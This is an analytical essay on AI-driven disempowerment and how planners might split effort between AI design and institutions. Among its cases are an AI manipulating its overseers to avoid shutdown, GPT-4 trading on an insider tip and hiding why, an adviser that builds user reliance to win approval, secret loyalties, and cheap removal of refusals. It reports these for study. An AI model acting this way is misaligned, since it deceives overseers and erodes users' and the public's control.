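Cost is unlikely to be the main problem for notes. Forethought roughly estimates that an AI-written note would cost between 1 and 10 cents. At 10 cents, a note on a post with 10,000 readers would cost a thousandth of a cent per reader. Checking every sentence as someone reads would cost much more, at least $1 and perhaps hundreds of dollars per hour of reading.

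Building such tools should also become easier as AI does more of the programming. In *AI for AI for Epistemics*, Forethought expects the difficulty to shift toward getting people to trust the right tools and checking whether those tools are accurate. Unlike forecasts, which can be checked against what happens, judgments about whether citizens still control their government may have no agreed answer to compare them with.

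Most people won't look for a tool that corrects them. A reader of Forethought's work suggested that the larger task may be getting people to want accurate beliefs, since people who feel threatened often put loyalty to their group ahead of accuracy. The usual ways around this are to build the tool into something people already use, or to give it to experts whom others rely on, much as the public benefits from satellites through weather forecasters.

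Hadshar thinks narrow adoption would often be enough. A few journalists who can search thousands of procurement contracts might reveal that one company runs most of a country's benefit decisions. But if only ministers and large companies have these tools, they will understand the public better than the public understands them. Forethought therefore wants governments, AI companies and opposition parties to get powerful tools at about the same time, so they can check one another.

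The tools could also become another shifted burden. *Architecting Trust in Artificial Epistemic Agents* (2026) warns that people may lose influence by relying on AI agents to process information. Forethought is especially concerned that an early tool could win people's trust without deserving it and then keep recommending itself. It suggests letting others inspect how the tools work. Organizations that can't afford to build them could test them and publish the results, which may be a better use of a small foundation's money than building a rival product.

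### Would accurate information change what people do?

Knowledge comes before the other protections in time, but it shouldn't necessarily get priority in the budget. In an invented example, a country corrects a loss only if people find out about it, enough of them agree, and they have the power to stop it. The chance of correction is then the product of three probabilities, and a planner can raise one of them by 20 percentage points.

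| | Country with strong institutions | Country with weak institutions |
|---|---|---|
| People find out | 40% | 80% |
| Enough of them agree | 50% | 80% |
| They can stop the loss | 80% | 20% |
| Chance of correction now | 16% | 13% |
| After helping people find out | 24% | 16% |
| After helping people agree | 22% | 16% |
| After giving people more power | 20% | 26% |

The planner should fund information in the first country and power in the second. In both, it is best to improve whatever people lack most, even though finding out always comes first. This assumes that a 20-point gain costs the same everywhere, which may not be true.

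Hadshar argues that knowledge helps against several dangers, which can change the result. If better journalism helped the second country notice and resist five losses, while a stronger court helped with only one, journalism would be the better choice. So the planner should count the losses each measure would help with before comparing the measures' effects on any single loss.

Nobody has these percentages for a real country, but a planner can name the people who could stop a particular loss and ask what each would do if they had accurate information and knew that the others had it too. The answers point to different measures:

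- They would act, but they don't know. Claimants who discovered that software had rejected them might appeal. The planner should pay for disclosure, reporting and monitoring.
- Each would act if the others did. Nurses may all dislike a new system while each believes that the rest accept it. A published survey or a union ballot could be enough.
- They know and want to act, but can't. The planner should strengthen political voice or economic stakes instead.
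- They know and prefer things as they are. A minister whose party depends on donations from an AI company won't change course because of a report, unless the report changes what voters do.

People may exaggerate how they would respond, so the planner should look at what happened after earlier disclosures. Legislators who ignored three critical audits will probably ignore a fourth. The planner can also look for the signs economists use to find a binding constraint. If journalists spend months extracting contracts from ministries, or unions hire their own experts to inspect software, information is probably scarce and worth having.

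A parliament could also run a small trial by briefing a random half of its members on automated decisions in their districts, then counting how many in each half ask questions or propose amendments. If more of the briefed members did so, that would show that a lack of information was part of what held members back. If there were no difference, the briefings might have been poor or members might have shared them with the other half, but the planner should still hesitate before paying for more.

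In the country with weak courts and state-owned AI revenue, most people probably know already that the ruler controls the money. They may not know how many police officers and technicians would refuse an order to cut off a protesting region. Helping those officers and technicians learn that they aren't alone might do much more than another exposé of the ruler's wealth, which would change little. It could also endanger them if the ruler learned their names, so an anonymous survey run from abroad would be safer than a public petition.

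## Divide effort between AI systems and human institutions

A planner who wants people to be able to contest automated welfare decisions can work on the software or on the agency. The software company could train its system to explain each rejection and mention the right to appeal. The legislature could give claimants a hearing before an official. Both might help, but a foundation that pays for one has less money for the other.

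One argument for starting with AI systems is that few companies make them. ChatGPT alone has more than 800 million weekly users, according to *Who's in Charge?* (Sharma, McCain and colleagues, 2026). Its developer can change the answers they all get by training the assistant differently, while a campaign for new laws has to succeed country by country.

People who would start with institutions argue that competition rewards a firm for replacing its clerks however well the software behaves, so bad design isn't the cause of disempowerment.

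### What assistants do to the people who use them

The best evidence that design matters comes from Sharma and colleagues' study of 1.5 million consumer conversations with Anthropic's assistant, Claude, from one week in December 2025. They call an interaction disempowering if it makes someone's beliefs less accurate, their value judgments less their own, or their actions less faithful to their values. In one of their examples, someone who wants to protect a forest asks an AI to write a public comment on a plan to clear it, and the comment doesn't reflect their position. If thousands of residents did this, the local council would receive AI-written comments that didn't reflect the residents' views.

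Transcripts rarely show what a person values, so the researchers mostly measured the potential for disempowerment. One AI model discarded clearly irrelevant conversations, such as purely technical ones, and a stronger model rated the rest from "none" to "severe". More than 95% of its ratings were within one level of a human's, a loose standard on a four-level scale.

| Measure | Share of conversations |
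|---|---|
| Severe potential to distort beliefs | 0.076%, or about 1 in 1,300 |
| Signs that a user had adopted a distorted belief | 0.048% |
| Signs that a user had acted against their own values | 0.018% |
| Moderate or severe potential of any kind, relationships and lifestyle | About 8% |
| Moderate or severe potential of any kind, society and culture | About 5% |
| Moderate or severe potential of any kind, software development | Under 1% |

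Even at a rate below 0.1%, an assistant with 100 million conversations a day would have about 76,000 with severe potential to distort beliefs. Most of the examples are personal, though. Some users sent former partners messages that Claude had drafted and immediately regretted it. Others became convinced that relatives were spying on them. These are real harms, but they don't show that people are losing influence over governments or employers.

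Users' ratings are more worrying for a planner, because conversations with moderate or severe disempowerment potential received a higher share of thumbs-up ratings than average. Users who had acted and regretted it gave low ratings, but those who had adopted a false belief gave above-average ratings, presumably because they hadn't noticed it was false.

AI companies use such preferences to train a preference model, which predicts how much people will like an answer, and then train the assistant to produce answers that score well. Sharma and colleagues wrote 360 prompts that invited disempowering answers, generated 32 answers to each, and used a preference model to select among them. The selected answers were about as disempowering as answers picked at random, even though Anthropic had trained the model to favor helpful, honest and harmless answers. So ordinary training probably won't fix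 the problem, and a company that deliberately fixes it may get worse ratings than its rivals.

The study covers one company's product, and that company's models rated the conversations. Among conversations that users had rated, the share with potential for disempowerment rose between late 2024 and late 2025, but the researchers can't tell whether the assistant, its users or the people who leave ratings had changed.

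### An adviser that gains by being followed

People can always ignore an assistant that only talks, so it seems safe. Oberman (2026), in *Individual Disempowerment through an Advice Channel*, uses a mathematical model to show why this can fail over a long relationship. Let ε be the share of a person's behavior that follows the advice. After each message it becomes:

new ε = (1 − δ)ε + η(1 − ε)

Here η is how strongly the message builds reliance, and δ is how fast reliance fades. Oberman gives the example of someone who asks for driving directions, finds them usually right, stops checking, and after a year can't find the way alone.

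The adviser in the model receives approval for each message. It can give the most useful answer, or a slightly less useful one that lowers approval by c now but increases the user's reliance by η. A user with reliance ε rates later answers higher by αε. If reliance never fades, building it increases the adviser's total weighted approval when γ, the weight of the next message's approval relative to this one's, is above c/(αη + c).

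With Oberman's numbers (α = 1, c = 0.1 and η = 0.01), the threshold is 0.91. If γ is 0.95, the adviser that collects the most approval builds reliance for 64 messages, until the person follows it about 47% of the time. Even if nobody intends it, this happens when a company trains the adviser on approval over a long enough relationship.

Oberman compares three safeguards:

- **A check at launch** doesn't help. Reliance is low at that point, and no single message can move a person further than their current reliance allows, so every message passes while reliance grows.
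- **A cap on ε** limits what people lose of the result they could guarantee for themselves whatever the adviser said. The most they can lose, as a share of the best possible total, is the cap divided by 1 − γ. With γ at 0.95, a cap of 1% limits the loss to 20%, while a cap of 5% guarantees nothing. This is a worst case, and in Oberman's simplest example the loss only equals the cap.
- **A reset** returns reliance to zero at regular intervals, for instance by wiping the assistant's memory. With the numbers above, building reliance never pays in sessions of up to 15 messages, but does in sessions of 16.

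Caps and resets don't restore what people have already lost. If an adviser persuaded a man to sell his house, he still won't have it back after the company installs a cap. Caps and resets also don't stop people's skills from fading.

Nobody has measured these quantities for real users. The model also assumes that people either follow advice or ignore it, but they often learn from it and make a different plan. It isn't clear how a company would enforce a cap. It might ask users to write down their own choice before showing a recommendation, but many would find this annoying and switch to a rival. The guarantee covers one person's relationship with one adviser. Oberman points out that the institutions setting a cap are made up of people who also use AI, so a regulator might ask an assistant how high the cap should be.

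The model is still useful to AI testers because it shows that checking single answers can miss the whole effect. They would have to follow the same users for months or simulate long relationships.

### When a good goal isn't enough

Clark's *The Veto Variable* (2026) argues on philosophical grounds that people could lose authority to an AI system even if they endorsed its goal. This argument doesn't depend on competition between firms, so ending the race between companies would not remove the danger.

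Suppose an AI system runs health care for 10 million people and its goal is their total well-being. Harming patients would defeat that goal. But 1,000 officials can switch the system off, and there is a 1% chance that they will do so for reasons unrelated to health, such as a budget dispute. The system could remove that risk by manipulating the officials, for instance by controlling which reports they read. Even if this destroyed all of the officials' well-being, the total would fall by only 0.01%, while the expected gain is 1%. On Clark's assumptions, manipulation stops being worthwhile only if at least 1% of the population, or 100,000 people, can stop the system.

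This suggests one institutional remedy and two design remedies. A legislature could spread the power to stop an AI system among many people and institutions, such as local health boards and patients who can demand a human decision. A company could train the system to treat manipulating its overseers as forbidden, whatever the benefit. Or it could build a system that expects its overseers to catch its mistakes, which would give the system a reason to keep them independent.

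Clark assumes a system that assigns no value to human correction, and concedes that researchers dispute how common such systems are. The argument is also weaker if being governed without a say itself reduces everyone's well-being, since manipulation would then harm 10 million people instead of 1,000. It establishes an incentive under stated conditions, but provides little evidence of how strongly any current system would respond to it.

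### Rules for political and economic uses

Some design measures aim directly at the loops between wealth, government and citizens. In its constitution for Claude, published in January 2026, Anthropic tells the model to refuse to help anyone, including Anthropic, seize power illegitimately, as a soldier or an official could refuse. To judge legitimacy, the model should consider whether people are gaining power by fair methods, whether courts and voters can still check them, and whether they are acting openly. In the October 2025 version of its Model Spec, which sets out how its models should behave, OpenAI said it would not allow their use for mass surveillance or for eroding participation in civic life.

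There is little public evidence that such rules work. It's easy to test whether a model refuses to plan a coup, but a real seizure of power would more likely reach the model as hundreds of ordinary tasks, such as cleaning a voter list, summarizing officials' emails and drafting a reorganization, and no single task would look illegitimate. The conversations Sharma and colleagues studied took place before Anthropic published the constitution, so they aren't evidence of whether publishing it helped. Anthropic also says some of its specialized models don't fully fit the constitution.

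Anyone who can download a model can remove its refusals. In 2023 Lermen and co-authors did this to Meta's Llama 2 chat model for less than $200. A government with a few engineers could do the same to any open model good enough for its purposes.

**Law-following AI** is a proposal by the legal scholar Cullen O'Keefe and co-authors (2025) to design AI agents that refuse to break important laws even when their users order them to, much as a police officer should refuse an illegal order. They consider this most urgent for agents that work for the government. An advantage of the rule is that legislatures and courts, rather than a company, decide what it forbids. But it does not protect against a ruler who can change the law, and it covers only what the law already forbids.

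Existing models don't follow the law reliably either. In a 2023 simulation by Apollo Research, which tests AI systems for deception, GPT-4 ran a stock portfolio and received an insider tip. It often traded on the tip, although its managers disapproved of insider trading, and then usually hid the reason from them. Newer models may do better, but the example shows that a system can break a law without anyone asking it to.

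**AI delegates** would act for individuals, for instance by negotiating a worker's contract or answering a city's consultation. This could help people who can't afford a lawyer. But delegates are designed to take over decisions that depend on the user's values, and Sharma and colleagues treat handing over such decisions as a risk. Some users in their study let Claude write their messages and later said that the words hadn't been theirs. In Oberman's terms, ε is close to 1 for anything a delegate handles alone, so a cap on reliance would defeat the delegate's purpose. It's safer to let people set limits in advance, see what the delegate has agreed to, and cancel any agreement within a fixed time.

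AI delegates could also widen existing gaps. An employer's delegate may run on a better model than the worker's, and the same company may supply both delegates. Even an equally good delegate gives a worker little leverage if the employer doesn't need the worker.

### When a state objects to a company's limits

In 2026 the US government wanted Anthropic to drop limits on government use of Claude. According to the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026), US defense and intelligence agencies had used Claude since 2024. Anthropic's terms for the Department of Defense, which the Trump administration calls the Department of War, permitted offensive cyber operations and analysis of foreign intelligence but prohibited mass surveillance of Americans and lethal autonomous warfare.

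In the fall of 2025 the department told Anthropic to accept "all lawful uses". Anthropic gave up most of its restrictions but kept those two. Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, said the company did not consider Claude reliable enough for autonomous weapons, and that existing surveillance law had not anticipated AI. On February 24, 2026, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth gave the company three days to agree. If it refused, he said, the department would exclude it as a supply chain risk, or might use the Defense Production Act to compel it to provide Claude without the restrictions.

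Anthropic refused. On February 27 President Trump ordered every federal agency to stop using its products, and Hegseth barred defense contractors from doing business with the company. The department later canceled its contracts with Anthropic and began removing Claude from its systems, according to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*.

Two courts then reached different results under different laws:

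| | District court in California, August 27 | Appeals court in Washington, September 25 |
|---|---|---|
| Result | Largely for Anthropic | For the department, by two votes to one |
| Who can be a supply chain risk under the law | An adversary who might sabotage or subvert a product | Any person who might sabotage or "otherwise manipulate" a product |
| Main reasoning | The government had punished Anthropic for criticizing it | Training Claude to refuse certain tasks manipulates it, whatever the motive |

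The California ruling didn't require the department to buy Claude. Mondaq's *Federal Court Rules Government’s Anthropic Supply Chain Designation Was Unlawful Retaliation* reports that Anthropic won four of its five claims, including its claim that it had received no chance to respond. But the Washington ruling lets the department keep Claude out of its own systems and its contractors' work for it, according to National Law Review's *D.C. Circuit Upholds the Anthropic Ban*.

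On October 13, Anthropic asked the full appeals court to rehear the case, and the government opposed the request on November 18 (Foretek, 2026, *Feds Urge DC Circ. To Deny Anthropic Risk Suit Rehearing Bid*). Two days later, Morse predicted that the court would probably rehear it, because it had reversed rulings in favor of the executive in three major cases since 2018 (Morse, 2026, *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?*).

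A company can keep its rule against a state's wishes but may lose the state as a customer. The rule then protects the public only if other suppliers refuse too. Hegseth told Anthropic that many other vendors had never raised such concerns and "would never hold any veto power" over the department.

The rule would have been weak even if the department had accepted it. The U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California found that the limits for the department were purely contractual. Anthropic could not enforce them technically or directly see how the department used Claude. A forbidden use might have become known only through a leak or a lawsuit.

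Building a limit into the model makes it harder to ignore. In 2025 the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention, the US public health agency, used the standard commercial version of Claude, which refused some of its requests. The refusals took effect without any lawyer, but they also blocked legitimate work, and Anthropic soon adjusted the system for the agency. Under the Washington ruling, a built-in limit is also legally riskier for a defense supplier. Seventeen former national security officials warned the court that the ruling would discourage companies from setting safeguards, according to MeriTalk's *Former National Security Officials Warn Anthropic Ruling Threatens Federal AI Procurement*.

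Anthropic had some leverage because the department still wanted its product. Officials kept negotiating after the ban, and by August the government was discussing work with a newer model, Mythos. A company with a weaker model, or without money for two lawsuits, would have found it harder to refuse.

The department also had a serious argument. A company that decides how an army may use its tools holds unelected political power, and voters can't remove Amodei as they can a president. Amodei accepted that the department makes military decisions. But the department's standard of "all lawful uses", which is roughly what a law-following AI system would apply, is too weak where the law is out of date. The most legitimate solution would be for Congress to decide whether the government may use AI for mass surveillance, so that the same limit applies to every supplier.

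### Changing the incentives behind design

Institutions can also make companies want to design their systems differently.

**Liability** makes a company pay for harm its product causes. The EU's revised product liability rules cover software sold after December 9, 2026, and let people claim for death, injury, medically recognized psychological harm, property damage and destroyed data. A company whose assistant confirmed a user's delusions could therefore owe large damages, which might outweigh the benefit of extra thumbs-up ratings for agreeing with users. The rules don't cover a clerk's loss of bargaining power.

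Governments can use procurement to set conditions on the AI systems they buy. A city could require any welfare system to produce a record that claimants can use in an appeal. Governments buy enough software that companies may build such a feature once and sell it to everyone. Procurement rules can also remove protections, as when Hegseth ordered in January 2026 that every AI contract in his department include the "any lawful use" clause. So a legislature should put the most important conditions into law, where a single minister can't reverse them.

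**Audits** let outsiders check whether a system follows its published rules. Sharma and colleagues released the instructions they gave their rating models, so a regulator could apply the same test to other companies' assistants if it had access to the conversations. An auditor whom the company chooses and pays has a reason to be lenient, so it is better for a public body to choose the auditor and charge the company.

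A company's ownership structure affects who can change its published rules. Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust, whose members hold no shares in the company, can elect a majority of its directors, and OpenAI's nonprofit foundation appoints the directors of its business. These arrangements may protect a published rule from investors, but they don't give users or citizens a vote. A legislature could require the largest AI companies to announce changes to such rules several months in advance, which would at least give people time to object.

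Edelman and co-authors (2025) use "full-stack alignment" to mean aligning AI systems and institutions together with what people value. As Sharma and colleagues summarize it, Edelman and co-authors consider ranked preferences and written text too crude to represent values and call for richer, more structured models. Thumbs-up ratings illustrate the problem, since people gave them to conversations that could lead them to do things they would regret. A better account of someone's values could help a delegate bargain for them and help a regulator judge a market by more than what people buy.

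This is still a research program. Whoever decided whose account of people's values the systems use would have great influence. A more accurate account of what clerks value also wouldn't give them any power to get it.

### Five criteria for dividing the effort

| Criterion | A company changes its systems | A legislature changes the rules |
|---|---|---|
| Number of actors to persuade | A few companies, plus anyone who can retrain an open model | A majority in each country, and often its courts |
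| Speed | Weeks or months | Often years |
| Competitive cost | The company bears it alone | Every company in that market bears it |
| Ease of reversal | Managers can reverse it, perhaps without announcing it | A new majority can repeal it, usually in public |
| Who controls the rule afterwards | The company, and any state that can pressure it | The legislature and courts, or whoever captures them |

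How many actors a measure needs depends on its purpose. If one company stops its assistant from confirming delusions, its own users benefit whatever its rivals do. But refusing to help with mass surveillance works only if every adequate supplier refuses. As an invented example, suppose four companies could each do the job, and each independently has an 80% chance of keeping its refusal under pressure. The chance that all four do is only 41%, so a law against the surveillance with a 50% chance of passing and surviving would be more likely to work. If only one company could do the job, its refusal would have an 80% chance of stopping the surveillance. A planner should therefore find out how many suppliers a government could turn to before paying for a campaign to persuade one of them.

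Redesigning AI systems is faster than changing institutions, but competition between companies can cancel that advantage. Explaining why a claim was rejected does a company little harm, so persuasion may be enough to get companies to do it. Shortening an assistant's memory to limit reliance would drive some users to a rival, so a company is unlikely to do it unless the law requires the rival to do it too. Design work should start with changes that a company can make alone without losing much business.

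Who controls a measure and who can reverse it matter most when the measure is meant to prevent the abuse of state power. In the invented country where courts are weak and the government owns the data centers, the ruler can order local engineers to remove any refusals from the models, so domestic design rules offer almost no protection. Refusals built into foreign companies' models might still slow him down if he depends on those models. In the country with strong courts, a company's published rule offers more protection, because the company can defend it in court and voters can demand that other companies adopt it.

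The two kinds of effort should also support each other. A foundation that can't influence how a company trains its models could pay for independent tests of long conversations and give the results to regulators who write procurement rules. A city council could buy only systems that let claimants demand a human decision, but it would then need to keep caseworkers to make those decisions. People inside AI companies can push for changes to the systems and also argue for outside audits, which would continue after they leave.

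For wages and ownership, most of the effort should go to institutions. No published rule requires a model to refuse to do a clerk's work because the clerk would lose bargaining power, and a company that adopted one would lose the sale to a rival. Model rules also can't give the clerk a share in the company. For the politics of AI, the Washington ruling suggests an institutional change that would take little effort and have a large effect on design. Congress could amend the law on supply chain risks so that a safeguard the supplier disclosed before the sale doesn't count as manipulation. The department could still choose another supplier, but it could no longer use a disclosed limit as grounds for banning a company from other contractors' defense work.

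## Test where pressure goes when one channel is closed

If Congress stopped the Department of Defense from banning suppliers over limits they had disclosed, the department would still want AI without those limits. It might buy from a company that sets none, or have its own engineers remove the refusals from an open model. The earlier two-variable example left out this rerouting, which happens because a barrier usually leaves the incentive in place.

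Some rerouting is evasion, where people keep doing what a rule forbids but disguise it. If a law says that officials must decide disability claims, a ministry could have them sign whatever the software recommends. Inspectors can catch this if the law defines a decision clearly enough. Other rerouting is substitution, where people reach the same goal legally. The ministry could pass the claims to a private contractor that the law doesn't cover, and inspectors couldn't object.

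A barrier can also shift power to someone else. If a legislature banned private companies from running benefit systems, the ministry would gain the influence over claimants that the companies lost, and would then need oversight itself.

### What donors did after the 2002 reform

American campaign finance is a good place to study rerouting, because donors have to report many of their gifts and Congress has sometimes closed one channel while leaving another open. Issacharoff and Karlan's *The Hydraulics of Campaign Finance Reform* (1999) compares political money to water, which "has to go somewhere". Donors give because they care about the outcome and believe money affects it, and a limit on giving doesn't change either of these. So limits on gifts to candidates would push money to the parties, and limits on gifts to parties would push it to independent groups.

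They expected this to make politics worse. A candidate must take positions on many issues and a party must hold a coalition together, but an independent group can campaign on one issue and answer only to its donors. In Wisconsin, independent spending rose sharply after new contribution limits took effect in 1994.

Congress soon provided a test. Federal law limited what anyone could give a candidate, but parties could accept unlimited gifts known as soft money until the Bipartisan Campaign Reform Act of 2002 banned them. Political groups called 527s, after a section of the tax code, could still accept unlimited gifts. The consumer group Public Citizen, which wanted to limit those too, gave the totals in *The Last Major "Soft Money" Loophole*:

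| Unlimited gifts for federal elections | 2002 cycle | 2004 cycle |
|---|---|---|
| To parties | $591 million | None |
| To 527 groups | $151 million | $405 million |
| Total (rounded) | $741 million | $405 million |

The 527 groups raised $254 million more than before, which equals 43% of what the parties lost. The true displaced share was probably lower. The 2002 elections were midterms and 2004 was a presidential year, so without the reform both the parties and the 527s would probably have raised more than they did in 2002. According to the Center for Effective Government's *Study Looks at Independent 527s in 2004 Election*, the researchers who compiled the totals concluded that 527s had not replaced party soft money. (The summary mistakes the $337 million drop for the amount that remained.)

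The parties found about three million new contributors and raised more in limited gifts in 2004 than in limited and unlimited gifts combined in 2002. The reform could therefore be called a success at making parties depend less on a few very large donors, but not at reducing money in politics.

Some donors moved much more readily than others. Most corporations that had given large amounts of soft money did not become major funders of 527s, according to *Financing the 2004 Election*. This was probably because, as Issacharoff and Karlan had noticed, many institutions give to both sides to stay on good terms with whoever wins. An independent advertisement for one candidate offends the other, so these donors found 527s a poor substitute for soft money.

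Rich individuals with strong views did not have this worry. Michael J. Malbin, head of the Campaign Finance Institute, told the Senate that 73 of the 113 people who gave 527s at least $250,000 in 2004 had formerly given soft money (*Testimony of Michael J. Malbin*, 2005). Those 73 had given the parties $50 million over the previous two election cycles, and they gave 527s $157 million in the 2004 cycle. Consultants for some 527s admitted that the groups could run harsher advertisements than a candidate or party because they were less accountable.

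Evidence from the states also suggests that limiting party money may move power toward people with stronger views. *Campaign Finance and Political Polarization* compared the 20 most professional state legislatures, where members have the most pay, staff and time in session. The gap between the median Democrat and the median Republican on a scale of political views was 1.56 in states that limited party money and 1.15 in states that did not. In an analysis that followed legislatures over time, limits on parties were still associated with more polarization in this group, but the effect was not significant across all legislatures. States that limit parties also tend to limit individual donors, which makes the two effects hard to separate.

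The Congressional Research Service's *Section 527 Political Organizations* describes a dispute about why the 527s grew. The reform's supporters blamed the Federal Election Commission for failing to enforce existing law, while critics said the ban had predictably redirected the money. They disagreed about whether donors were evading the law or moving to a legal channel. Better enforcement might have been enough to stop evasion, but closing a legal channel would have required a new law, and donors might then have moved again.

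Malbin described nonprofit groups, such as trade associations and advocacy organizations, as the likely next channel. They usually don't have to name their donors, but politics can't be their main purpose, and their donors may owe gift tax. If each new channel is less attractive to donors than the last, a series of barriers can reduce total giving even though none stops every donor.

The Supreme Court's 2010 *Citizens United* decision reopened a channel by invalidating bans on independent election spending by corporations, which about half the states had. *Citizens United, States Divided* (Spencer and Wood, 2014) used the 18 states with available data to compare those that lost a ban with those that had never had one. Between 2006 and 2010 independent spending rose in both groups, but more than twice as much in the states that lost a ban. Nearly all the new money went through nonprofits and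 political committees whose donors the public could not easily identify. The bans had probably been holding back some independent spending, though the comparison doesn't establish how much of the new money was diverted from other channels.

### Displacement is often partial

Criminologists face the same question when better locks or street lighting protect one neighborhood, because burglars might move to the next. *Assessing the Extent of Crime Displacement and Diffusion of Benefits* (2009), by Rob Guerette and Kate Bowers, reviewed 102 evaluations of such projects, which contained 574 observations of whether crime had shifted, for instance to another place, time or target. It had shifted in 26% of them. In 27%, crime had instead also fallen where the project made no changes. Only 13 evaluations had enough data to estimate the overall effect, but where crime did move to nearby places, the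 increase tended to be smaller than the original reduction.

This carries over to AI only in part. A burglar who finds a locked door may go home because he was acting on an opportunity, while an AI company with billions of dollars at stake can pay lawyers to look for a way around a rule. But benefits can spread in AI policy too, as when a supplier adds a feature for one city and then sells it to everyone. A planner should therefore estimate displacement separately for each group that a rule affects. Corporations and rich individuals responded differently to the same ban in 2004, so an average across both would have been inaccurate for each.

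### The share that decides whether a barrier is worthwhile

A barrier that displaces 43% of the influence it blocks still removes 57%, if each displaced dollar has the same effect as before. Issacharoff and Karlan thought displaced money could do more harm because nobody moderates it. At 43% displacement, the barrier would be counterproductive only if a displaced dollar did more than 2.3 times the harm of an ordinary one. At 80%, the threshold falls to 1.25 times.

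When one channel is closed, where the pressure reappears matters as much as how much reappears. In the earlier two-variable example, cutting c, the political loss caused by each point of economic loss, from 0.3 to 0.1 lowered the growth factor from 1.10 to 0.98. Suppose a law makes this cut by keeping AI companies from turning their profits into influence over legislators. The companies might respond by funding the institutes that train legislators' staff, which would raise d because lost political influence would take longer to recover. Or they might spend the money on automating the jobs that displaced workers would have moved into, which would raise a because economic losses would last longer.

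| Share of the cut that reappears | Growth factor if it reappears in d | Growth factor if it reappears in a |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.98 | 0.98 |
| Half | 1.00 | 1.07 |
| All | 1.02 | 1.16 |

Even if all the pressure moves into d, the barrier helps, because 1.02 is still below the original 1.10. Losses would grow again, but slowly. If the pressure moves into a instead, the barrier does more harm than good once about two-thirds of the pressure reappears there. The example and its numbers are invented, but they give a reason not to accept "they will just find another way" as an argument against a measure until someone has said which way, and how much damage it would do.

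### State AI laws and the money against them

The US fight over state AI laws looks like a case of pressure moving from one channel to another. In May 2024 Colorado passed a law against discrimination by AI systems that help make decisions such as whom to hire, though its legislature later delayed when it takes effect. In May 2025 the House of Representatives voted to pre-empt state AI laws by banning their enforcement for ten years, but the Senate removed the ban in July by 99 votes to 1.

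The following month, AI executives and investors launched Leading the Future, a network of political committees (HR NEWS, *AI Money Went Looking for Kingmaker Power in the Midterms*, 2026). It includes a nonprofit arm that can run advertisements about issues without naming its donors. Scripps News reported in *AI interest groups pour tens of millions of dollars into 2026 election* (2026) that the network had $125 million in funding from donors including Greg Brockman, the president of OpenAI, and the investors Marc Andreessen and Ben Horowitz. California passed a safety law for the largest AI developers in September 2025. In December, New York followed, and President Trump ordered the Justice Department to challenge state AI laws in court.

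In April, Fox News' *AI-backed super PAC expands into multiple GOP primaries after claiming early wins* reported that Leading the Future was supporting candidates in both parties' 2026 primaries who opposed a patchwork of state rules. The super PAC also spent $8 million against Alex Bores, who had written New York's AI law and was running for Congress. He lost in June. On September 29, Trump and six technology companies, including OpenAI and Anthropic, signed an accord on internal controls and outside auditors. The Associated Press' *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to 'self-police' AI development* (2026) describes the accord as voluntary, and no court can enforce it.

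Bloomberg's account of the November elections, in NDTV Profit's *AI Safety Advocates Make Gains After $110 Million Midterm Fight* (2026), compares the network with its main rival:

| | Leading the Future | Public First |
|---|---|---|
| Aim | Light federal regulation | Stricter oversight |
| Spending | At least $54 million | Over $63 million, by its own count |
| Congressional candidates elected | 41 of 48, with two races uncalled | 10 of 17 |
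| In the Bores primary | $8 million against him | $15 million for him |

The sequence shows that people who wanted to be free of state rules tried Congress, the courts and elections within about a year, and could still use the others after losing in one. It doesn't show that the Senate vote caused the election spending. Leading the Future copied a network that the cryptocurrency industry had used in 2024, so its founders might have wanted one regardless of the Senate vote. The California and New York laws came after its launch, so they can't have prompted it, although earlier bills might have. If the donors were replacing lobbying with election spending, their lobbying should have shrunk as their election spending grew, whereas if both grew, they were adding a channel.

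The election results are even weaker evidence of what the money achieved. Leading the Future backed many candidates in safe seats, who would probably have won anyway. Bores lost even though his supporters at Public First outspent Leading the Future by almost two to one. Leading the Future also spent more than $2 million on the campaign of Byron Donalds, who won the governorship of Florida and came out in favor of state AI regulation. UA.News' *AI-linked committees spent $4.8m backing losing Graham* reports that two pro-industry committees spent that sum on a Republican Senate candidate who lost in South Carolina.

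Two-thirds of voters told the NBC exit poll that AI would do society more harm than good. Brockman withdrew a planned second gift of $25 million after a revolt by OpenAI employees. HR NEWS cites an analysis by The Intercept in which only 5% of the two networks' direct spending went to contested general-election races. The Intercept attributes the retreat to public hostility. UA.News gives a compatible explanation, that Leading the Future had concentrated on primaries because it thought money did more there to make a candidate known and shape their views on AI.

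Measures of this kind of influence should include the donors' other gifts. *Dems made Big Tech a foil — and they couldn't stop winning* (Miller, Dahlkamp and Wendler, 2026) puts Andreessen and Horowitz's total for the election at $116 million, about twice what the whole network spent.

It's also unclear why the companies signed the accord. They may have wanted to make a binding law seem unnecessary, or they may have been responding to public alarm over a series of AI-enabled hacks. Anthropic signed it while funding Public First, so the signatories did not share one position on regulation. A planner could watch whether legislators start citing the accord as a reason to vote against binding rules.

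Most bills need 60 votes in the Senate. Leading the Future's spokesman pointed out that AI regulation can't pass without them, so 41 senators can block a strict federal law. But 41 senators can normally also block a law that would override state rules. This makes state laws a stronger barrier than you would expect from the spending totals, unless the courts strike them down.

Supporters of regulation also risk shifting influence to AI companies. Half of the $80 million that Scripps News reports for Public First's main committee came from Anthropic. If its candidates write strict AI laws, some of those legislators will owe their seats partly to an AI company that the laws are supposed to restrain.

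### When a check on one side strengthens the other

Rose Hadshar, a researcher at Forethought, thinks interventions against concentrated power may often move it somewhere else. Her main example is auditing AI systems for secret loyalties, which are hidden dispositions to serve one person or group. In her interview with 80,000 Hours, she imagines the head of an AI company instructing its systems to build such a loyalty into the next generation, which then builds it into the one after. If governments and armies bought those systems, that person could later take control of them. Audits might detect the loyalty before then.

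But the same audits could weaken companies as a check on governments. A well-intentioned company might hide a means of deactivating its systems in case a government used them to seize power, and auditors would find that too. In an interview with Zershaaneh Qureshi, Hadshar said that government oversight of AI companies makes a takeover by a company less likely but can make it easier for officials to abuse their position. For example, a head of state might have military systems trained to obey him personally instead of the law.

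Suppose a company and a government each have a 4% chance of seizing power, and audits lower the company's chance to 1%. The audits reduce the total danger only if the government's chance stays below 7%. Nobody knows the real numbers, but a planner can ask which side already faces weaker checks. If a ruler controls the courts, an audit that reports only to him may well make things worse.

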